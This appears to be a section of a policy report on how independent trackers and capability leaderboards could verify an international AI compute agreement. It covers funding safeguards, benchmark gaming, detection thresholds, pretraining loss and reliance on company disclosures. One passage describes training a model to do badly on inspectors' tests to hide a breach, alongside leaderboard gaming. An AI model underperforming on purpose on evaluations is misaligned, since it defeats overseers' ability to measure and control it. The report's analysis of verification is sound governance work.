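There is no known case of funding biasing a tracker's published figure on training compute, chips or data centers. Bak-Coleman and Gyges show close connections, but neither identifies a number that was wrong because of those connections. The known errors have ordinary explanations and don't all go in the same direction. Epoch AI overcounted Amazon's Trainium2 chips but undercounted Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

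This is only mildly reassuring, because bias would be hard to detect. For example, someone who wanted a high count of Hopper chips in 2024 could use the lowest price in Epoch AI's range, which gives 28% more chips than the highest price, and the choice would look defensible. In medicine, where researchers can compare thousands of studies, a Cochrane review cited by Bak-Coleman found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI measurement has too few independent estimates of the same quantities for a similar comparison.

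### Safeguards

Existing organizations already use most of the safeguards that a treaty body might want.

| Safeguard | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish donors and amounts | Epoch AI | Doesn't show who funds the donors or what clients pay |
| Refuse money from AI companies and their staff | METR | Free access to models is also worth money |
| Limit one group's share of funding | METR, under an earlier rule | A donor outside the group can still dominate |
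| Never let payment depend on the result | Apollo Research | The client can hire someone else next time |
| Exclude staff with a financial interest | Apollo Research | Doesn't cover friendships or future jobs |
| Invite outside review | IPCC | Reviewers may come only after a scandal |

METR and Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, disagree about whether companies should pay. Apollo Research generally asks them for a fair market price, but refuses other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. METR has become stricter over time. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, up to half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*

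A ceiling on each donor's share of a tracker's funding could do more harm than good. If Epoch AI had limited Coefficient Giving to half of its listed donations, it could have accepted only $2.2 million from the charity, matching what everyone else gave. Its total would have been $4.4 million instead of $50 million, and several of its datasets would probably not exist. A treaty body should first help the tracker find other money, then phase in any ceiling.

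The AI industry could easily afford to fund AI measurement. All of Epoch AI's listed donations since 2022 equal about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because philanthropy is unpredictable and provides too little. A common fund would weaken each company's influence over the evaluators. But the article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, start the fund, and the companies might all prefer lenient evaluators. The treaty body should therefore choose who receives the money.

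### If the main donor leaves

A tracker that depends on one donor may also close if that donor loses interest. Meta owned Papers with Code, a free website that recorded AI models' test results, and shut it down in July 2025. Epoch AI looks secure for now. It said in its 2025 impact report that it was trying to raise another $3 million, and Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. But that grant is 45% of all the donations Epoch AI has listed, so it would be difficult to replace.

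If Epoch AI closed, a successor could build on its public data and code. It would have more trouble replacing the experts who advise Epoch AI privately and the staff who know why they chose each assumption. It would also need money for new satellite images.

Replacing one tracker with another would be a particular problem for an agreement that limited growth, because a difference between their methods could look like a change in a country's stock of chips. The treaty body could tell the two apart only if both trackers had estimated the same year, so it should pay the departing tracker to keep working for a year alongside its replacement.

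The treaty body could also fund the trackers, but its money would come from the governments it was checking. A government that disliked an estimate could withhold its contribution. To prevent that, the agreement could require each government to pay several years in advance and let the body sign contracts with trackers for the same period. A tracker could then publish an unwelcome figure without risking next year's budget.

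## Could public capability leaderboards show that an agreement is being broken?

Anyone can test a model once its developer releases it, so a treaty body could investigate models that are unusually capable for their declared training compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. Even if the cause was a better training method rather than a hidden training run, the body would learn that its compute threshold no longer covered the models its drafters were worried about.

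### How four measures work

LMArena turns its users' votes into a rating for each model, chosen so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. But the ratings measure what voters like, and most voters can't check a long proof or a complex program.

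Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on every model and averages the results into its Intelligence Index. This makes the scores easier to compare than those that developers report for their own models. When models get too good at a test, the company replaces it. When the fourth version of the index came out in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had got worse. A treaty body could therefore compare scores only within one version.

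The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, even though few models have taken all of them. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best fit the known results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

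Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian method on November 4, 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it as results come in. This lets Epoch AI calculate how likely one AI model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for the same comparison with Claude Fable 5.1. A treaty body could use such a probability more easily than two overlapping intervals.

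*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out a weakness in the new method. The curve in the formula never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability and has to be replaced with a slightly lower number. The choice of number matters because a score of 99.9% implies an ability 1.5 times as far above the curve's midpoint as a score of 99% does.

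METR's time horizon measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

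### Scores of American and Chinese models

Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, has the highest ECI score so far, 174. GPT-6 Astra has a score of 169, although Lee earlier reported 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The change of method moved scores by only about one point on average, so other changes, such as new test results, may explain part of the difference.

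The scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to December 2025, calculated with the older method, include Chinese models and intervals.

| Model | Country | Released | ECI score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | US/UK | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | November 2025 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |
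| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.5 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.5 to 146.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.4 to 146.7 |

The best Chinese models were about nine points behind, roughly level with the leading American models of the previous spring. But the interval for Qwen3-Max is 13 points wide, and its upper end is above GPT-5.2's central score.

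METR's time horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's data includes few Chinese models. Its update log up to May 2026 shows no Chinese model added after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. METR also skipped some American models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and warns readers not to treat its list as complete. A treaty body that relied on METR's time horizons would watch American companies much more closely than Chinese ones.

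### How developers can raise a score without a better model

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. A treaty body that took the first ranking as a measurement of the released model would have wrongly inferred a jump in capability.

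Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that large companies had other advantages on LMArena. Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and companies could choose which results to publish. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. A company can use this data to train its models on the kinds of requests LMArena's users make.

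Private testing helps a developer get a higher rating even if all the versions it tests are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and their ratings came out 17 points apart. If random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical versions will on average be rated about 20 points too high. New votes after publication should gradually remove this advantage. LMArena disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version that users prefer.

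Training data can also contain test questions, which can inflate a model's scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new questions in the style of a popular math test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, though the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. An index that combines many tests reduces the distortion from any one of them, but it doesn't help if developers have trained on material like all of them.

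METR keeps many of its tasks private, but *How to game the METR plot* objects that their topics are public. A company could train a model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to game the test, and the model could then score a longer time horizon without getting better at other work. The post also argues that much of the discussion of AI progress in 2025 was based on only 14 prompts.

Companies now use all these tricks to make their models score higher. Under an agreement, a company that had broken a limit would want a low score. It could release a smaller model, cap the time the model spends reasoning, or train it to do badly on the tests that inspectors use. Leaderboard operators have much less experience of catching attempts to lower scores.

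### Tests that models outgrow

A test can't distinguish between models that get nearly everything right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a more than 12-fold range, equal to about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace that Faisal reports. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. In May 2026, it began warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

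Shorter horizons are uncertain too. METR treats human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An accusation would therefore have to rely on the horizon of a particular model, which is less reliable than the trend.

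The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

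METR released a larger set of tasks in November 2026. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes in its full title the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the problem is cost. To have three people attempt each of 100 40-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

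Longer tasks also tend to need judgment, which software can't score automatically. In one of the new tests, models had to design an evaluation for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ECI also misses this kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

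### Models that outsiders can't test

Leaderboards include only models that developers let testers use, and companies keep stronger ones internal. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon only once the model is public. If a company trained a model in breach of an agreement, used it for months to speed up its own research, and never released it, no leaderboard would show anything unusual.

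Private access helps only if the evaluator can publish what it finds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine unreleased models and internal evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR's graph of Anthropic's models gives a rough idea of how far unreleased models can be ahead of public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026, on LessWrong) compared two unreleased models with public ones of the same date and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. However, the unreleased and public models may be two versions of the same underlying models, and there was no agreement at the time, so companies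 had no breach to hide.

### How large a jump would stand out

A treaty body could compare each company's new model with the one it released six months earlier. The record ECI score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, so a normal gain over six months is about 10 points.

The body also has to allow for measurement error. If the intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are 90% intervals, the standard error is about 2.2 points for a single score and about 3.1 points for the difference between two scores. To limit false alarms to 5%, the body would have to ignore anything less than 5 points above the normal gain, so it would investigate gains of 15 points or more.

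Comparing two Llama models with known training compute gives an estimate of how much a hidden run would add to a score. Llama 3.1 405B used 53 times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and scored 11 points higher, or about 6.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, someone who secretly used ten times the permitted compute might gain 6.5 points, and someone who used three times the limit might gain only 3.

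The result also depends on what the treaty body considers normal. If it used Anthropic's trend of 29 points a year, it would expect 14.5 points in six months, and the threshold for investigation would rise to about 20.

| Company | Average gain in six months | Chance of an alarm at 15 points | Chance of an alarm at 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the limit, improves by 20 points a year | 10 | 5% | Under 1% |
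| Obeys the limit, improves by 29 points a year | 14.5 | 44% | 4% |
| Exceeds the limit threefold, otherwise 20 points a year | 13.1 | 27% | 1% |
| Exceeds the limit tenfold, otherwise 20 points a year | 16.5 | 69% | 13% |

At 15 points, the treaty body would be more likely to investigate an honest company with good researchers than a company that used three times the permitted compute. At 20 points, it would miss nearly every violator. These chances are also optimistic, because they are based on companies improving at a perfectly steady pace.

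Real models have made jumps like these without a huge training run. OpenAI's o1 scored 13 points higher than the GPT-4o version from four months earlier. With the 15-point rule adjusted for the shorter period, that gain would be enough to trigger an investigation, yet o1 probably took little extra training compute. GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 five months later, though Epoch AI thinks its final training run was smaller.

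Experts also disagree about what rate of progress is now normal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. A LessWrong user disagrees in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's scores sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, a treaty body should expect a sudden jump from any company that catches up on a known method.

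### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring models at an earlier stage, by their pretraining loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it. Companies could agree on common limits and not cross one until they understood and could monitor their existing models well enough. To start, OpenAI published its own models' losses on a fixed sample of its internal code.

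overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

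Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

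The cause is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts Ord's explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

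If OpenAI's pre-training did accelerate, leaderboards are probably a poor way to detect hidden training. The acceleration would be the largest known change in the company's pre-training pace, yet Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. Outsiders learned of it because OpenAI told them. The indexes may have missed it because, as METR suggests, some models make better use of long answers, so test scores can rise while loss hardly changes, and loss can fall while scores hardly change.

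Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve, which also shows loss falling faster in 2026, though less clearly. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes three problems Kaplan sees with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by adjusting how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

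Kaplan's examples from OpenAI illustrate the first problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (Anthropic's version of the ECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but their scores differed by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points lower than o3.

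A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, after removing differences in loss, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would cut a gain of 20 points a year to about 10. Ivanov isn't sure the same would hold, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

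A treaty body would also struggle to check the loss a company declares. Anyone can calculate the loss of a model whose pre-trained weights are public, as those of some Chinese models are, but outsiders can't do this for a closed American model. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code as the test text, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two companies' loss curves fall but not the losses. The treaty body would need its own text that no model had been trained on, and inspectors who could run each company's pre-trained models on it. It would also have to measure loss per character instead of per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

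### Using scores to update a threshold

Leaderboards are more useful for checking whether a compute threshold still makes sense. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws assumed greater capability would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. Anthropic's recent disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests the warning was justified.

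ECI scores can show how much more capable models below a fixed compute threshold have become. GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train and scored 125.8. Two years later, an updated version of DeepSeek-V3, whose original training took about a seventh as much compute, scored 136.5. An agreement with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-4 but not the higher-scoring DeepSeek model.

A treaty body could use this comparison without accusing anyone, so an error of a few points would matter much less. To do the kind of testing the MIRI draft allows, the body could give a set of secret questions to models just above the threshold when the agreement is signed, and record their scores. Each year it could give the same questions to the best models below the threshold, and propose lowering the limit once those models did as well.

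## How far do the trackers depend on company disclosures and on one another?

Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's help, but they usually can't estimate how much computing power a company has until the company, a supplier or a rival publishes something. If several trackers started from the same statement, a treaty body could easily overestimate the strength of its evidence.

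### What the estimates start from

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are less certain for companies that disclose less. CoreWeave's row in the table shows the chips it had running, while the other rows show the computing power each developer used.

| Company | Main starting point | 90% interval (H100-equivalents) | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Its own filings on chips and power | 758,000 to 805,000 | 1.1 |
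| OpenAI | Power figures it published | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | A leaked OpenAI memo | 842,000 to 1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Estimates of Google's chips, a remark by its finance chief | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Estimates of Meta's chips, analysts' views on their use | 606,000 to 1.64 million | 2.7 |

In its IPO filing, CoreWeave reported having 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024. In 2025 it reported its power every quarter but not its chip count, so Epoch AI inferred the count from the power. The uncertainty interval for that estimate is probably too narrow because Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave's figures covered only IT power. For OpenAI's similar figures, it allowed a 10% chance that they included cooling and other overheads.

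Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, about 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. But press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending that year at only 42% of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year or paid less for its chips. It also widened the interval around its estimate because OpenAI might be biased.

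Even company disclosures can contain estimates. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, but many of them buy through server makers. Nvidia says in its annual report that it estimates revenue from these indirect customers. It also changes which customers it groups together, so Epoch AI has to work out whether a given percentage includes Meta.

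Companies have to file permits for data centers, but they disclose much of the other evidence voluntarily. For example, Epoch AI has used Elon Musk's posts about Colossus and an impact report by Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene site.

### Developers disclose less about training

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most secretive about training data and training compute.

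Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers revised their criteria in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The new criteria might explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, but the addition of other companies can't. Trackers would be particularly affected if Meta became less open, because Epoch AI used the published details of Meta's Llama models to test its estimation methods.

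Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index submitted reports on their own models. The researchers had to prepare the other six, including those for Anthropic, xAI and both Chinese companies.

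Hardware disclosure is also patchy. In its June 2026 study, Hugging Face found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. It found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models it could classify. A mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could count as a sign. Such a mention identifies the chipmaker, but to estimate training compute, outsiders would also need the chip model, the number of chips and how long they ran.

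The Hugging Face study uses a single list of models, from early May 2026, so it can't show a trend. It also covers models that anyone can download, whose developers tend to be more open. Epoch AI's notable models database lists the training hardware for only 38% of its closed models, and some of those entries may not come from the developer. A treaty body would most want to know about closed frontier models, but data on them are limited after early 2025, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a note on the growth of the largest training runs in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

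### New duties and voluntary figures

Some newer laws require disclosure, but little of the information about compute reaches the public. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record the training compute in technical documentation, which the EU AI Office can request. The public gets a summary of the training data instead. The Commission must also publish a list of models that pose systemic risk. If a model is on the list because of its compute, readers can infer that training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, but not how much more.

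California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers don't have to give the training compute in either document. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the reporting requirement would not apply to them.

| Disclosure | Information about compute | Who sees it |
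|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Training compute of each model | EU AI Office, on request |
| EU list of systemic-risk models | Which models the stricter rules cover, without totals | Public |
| SB 53 frameworks and reports | No figures required | Public |
| Anthropic's share-sale filing | Total spending on compute, mostly for research | Public |
| Anthropic's September 2026 figures | How it divided its research compute in one week | Public |

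Securities law has so far produced more useful public figures than AI law. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must submit before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

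The filing provides a rare test of earlier press reports. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The two quarters add up to about $9 billion, almost exactly the amount in the filing.

A treaty body would still have trouble converting the $8.9 billion into a number of chips. That sum would pay for about 1.0 million H100s running throughout the half-year at $2 per H100-hour, or 1.4 million at $1.50. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers might show the price. But according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, the company had not yet filed them in early November or disclosed how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US securities regulator to ask for this information.

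In September 2026, Anthropic also published three measures of AI development that no law required it to disclose, including how it allocates compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). From July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute, and research led by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

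One week may not be typical, and a percentage doesn't show how many chips were involved. If the research total was 500,000 H100-equivalents, 6% would be 30,000; if it was a million, 6% would be 60,000. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor such figures from inside the company, but until they do, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account.

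### How one estimate feeds another

Epoch AI's datasets share many inputs, even though they look like separate sources. The chip sales data provide the totals for the ownership data. Epoch AI uses the ownership data to guess which chips are in a data center, and it uses all three datasets to estimate how much compute each AI developer has.

Some of the figures in Epoch AI's chip ownership dataset depend on its data center dataset. Its figure for the chips xAI owned at the end of 2025, about 550,000 H100-equivalents, comes from its estimates of the company's two Colossus data centers, so a treaty body could not use xAI's entry in one dataset as an independent check on the other. The ownership figures for Amazon also depend partly on Epoch AI's analysis of Amazon's data centers.

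To avoid circular reasoning, when Epoch AI estimates the chips in a data center, it uses only the parts of the ownership data that don't depend on its data center estimates. It should therefore not use xAI's ownership figure to estimate the chips in the company's Colossus data center.

This keeps an estimate from being used as evidence for itself, but an error in a shared input can still affect several estimates. For example, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers in its estimates for many data centers, for CoreWeave's newer chips and for OpenAI's total. Epoch AI thinks the factor could be as high as 1.35. If it were, each megawatt would support 16% fewer chips than Epoch AI assumes, and all these estimates would be too high. Comparing them with one another would not reveal the error.

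The coverage figure for the data center list has a similar weakness. Epoch AI estimates that the list includes 46% of the world's working AI compute, but the world total comes from its own sales data. If Epoch cut that total by 5%, about as much as it did after Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 numbers, coverage would rise to 48% with no new sites added to the list.

Epoch AI's checks between datasets can also go wrong. To test its CoreWeave estimate, Epoch used its figures for Abilene in March 2026, which were 590 megawatts of IT power and 510,000 H100-equivalents, or 864 per megawatt. Applying that ratio to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts gave 734,000 H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate of 781,000.

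However, 590 megawatts appears to be Abilene's power for the whole facility, and the check should use IT power. Epoch AI lists each Abilene building at 147 megawatts for the whole facility and 103 megawatts of IT power, so four buildings would have 588 and 412 megawatts. With 412 megawatts, the check gives about 1.05 million H100-equivalents for CoreWeave, a third more than the main estimate. A mismatch is expected because Abilene has only Blackwell chips, while about half of CoreWeave's were older and less efficient, so it doesn't mean that the main estimate is wrong.

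Outside analysts are another shared source. Epoch AI draws on SemiAnalysis for Huawei's output, Nvidia's prices, the discounts that large buyers get, and how Google and Meta divide their chips. Epoch AI says that it depends heavily on the research that analysts make public, and that its own work is no substitute for the research they don't.

The analysts have to make assumptions too. The forecasts in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* depend on how many silicon wafers Chinese factories can process and on the yield, the share of chips that work. SemiAnalysis calls its yield assumption conservative. If the true yield were 40% instead of 30%, the same wafers would produce a third more chips. If a treaty body bought SemiAnalysis's workbook and found that it matched Epoch AI's Huawei total, it would learn very little from the match.

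### Why two matching estimates may count as one

Suppose a country declares 1 million chips. Two trackers each find that its companies spent $30 billion on chips, and both take the average price, $25,000, from the same analyst. Both estimate 1.2 million chips, so the country seems to have hidden 200,000. But if the real average price was $30,000, the country bought exactly 1 million chips and its declaration was accurate.

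Suppose there is a 10% chance that a price estimate is this far off. If each tracker had researched the price separately, the chance that both made the same mistake would be 10% of 10%, or 1%. Because they used the same analyst's estimate, the chance is still 10%. The second tracker adds no evidence about the price, however carefully it did its own calculation.

A shared error does less harm when the treaty body only wants to compare two companies. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 15 million chips, of which company A bought 20% and company B 15%. A has between 2 and 3 million chips and B between 1.5 and 2.25 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips than B whatever the total is. Epoch AI warns readers about this in its notes on the ownership data.

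Some checks are more independent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 based on its power capacity, and 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. The same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, so the close match a year later may be partly luck. *AI chip components documentation* describes another check, which compares the memory, packaging and other parts that Epoch AI's sales estimates would require with outside estimates of the supply.

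Before making a finding, a treaty body should trace each estimate to the original statement or observation behind it, and count those sources rather than the trackers. If the evidence were a satellite image, a sales report and five articles about one analyst's estimate, the body would count three sources, because all five articles rely on the same estimate.

### Would an agreement make companies more open?

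Companies have had good reasons to talk about their computing power. OpenAI's power figures showed its capacity roughly tripling each year, growth that appeals to investors. If an agreement capped computing power, the same figures could lead to an investigation, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against publishing them.

Losing one source would sometimes make an estimate only slightly less precise. Without OpenAI's power figures, Epoch AI could still base its estimate for OpenAI on reported spending, and the top of its interval would be 2.1 times the bottom instead of 1.8 times. If the spending reports also stopped, the estimate might become as uncertain as the one for Google DeepMind.

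Disclosures that other laws require would be more likely to continue. Nvidia would still have to report its revenue, and builders in the United States would still need permits. But Nvidia could say less about its customers. It gave no figure for its largest customers' share in the quarter that ended in October 2025, which suggests that it can choose whether to disclose this.

An agreement could more than make up for these losses if it required companies to publish the most important figures. The compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose would also give each company's methods, the likely error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that don't make AI more capable. Companies would first publish the accounts in their SB 53 frameworks, and later in financial reports or another channel with real legal liability. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could still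 lie, but expect many to check their figures more carefully if mistakes could land them in court.

Declarations could also improve the trackers. Epoch AI has been able to compare its cooling model with a site's true cooling capacity in only two cases. If inspectors measured 30 sites and shared the results, Epoch AI could find out how large its errors usually are and correct its method. The treaty body could then trust Epoch AI's estimates more for sites that inspectors had not reached.

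Trackers might copy the declarations. Suppose a tracker estimates that a country has 1.3 million H100-equivalents, the country declares 900,000, and the tracker adopts the official number because it looks more authoritative. The next year's declaration would then match the tracker's data, and the treaty body would no longer have any warning that 400,000 might be missing.

To prevent this, each tracker could deposit its estimates with the treaty body before governments submit their declarations. The tracker could then publish the declared figures in a separate column and keep updating its own estimates from other evidence. The treaty body should also save existing company statements before an agreement takes effect. Companies may have exaggerated some of these statements to impress investors, but they made them without a treaty limit in mind.
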